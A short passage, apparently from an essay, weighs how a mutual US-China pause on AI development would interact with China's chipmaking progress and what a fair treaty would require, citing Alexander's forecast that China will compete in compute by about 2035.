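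Timing may matter more than the size of the lead. Alexander points out in a footnote that America is mostly building AI, while China is mostly learning to make chips. If both stopped building AI under a treaty, China could keep improving its chips and would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. That gives Beijing a better reason to accept a mutual pause than its newspapers admit, and gives Washington a reason to be wary of one. A fair treaty would have to limit Chinese chipmaking too, compensate the United States, or wait five to ten years until China had caught up in chips. Alexander expects China to be a serious competitor in compute by about 2035, and access to American chips will be worth less to Beijing each year as its own factories improve.
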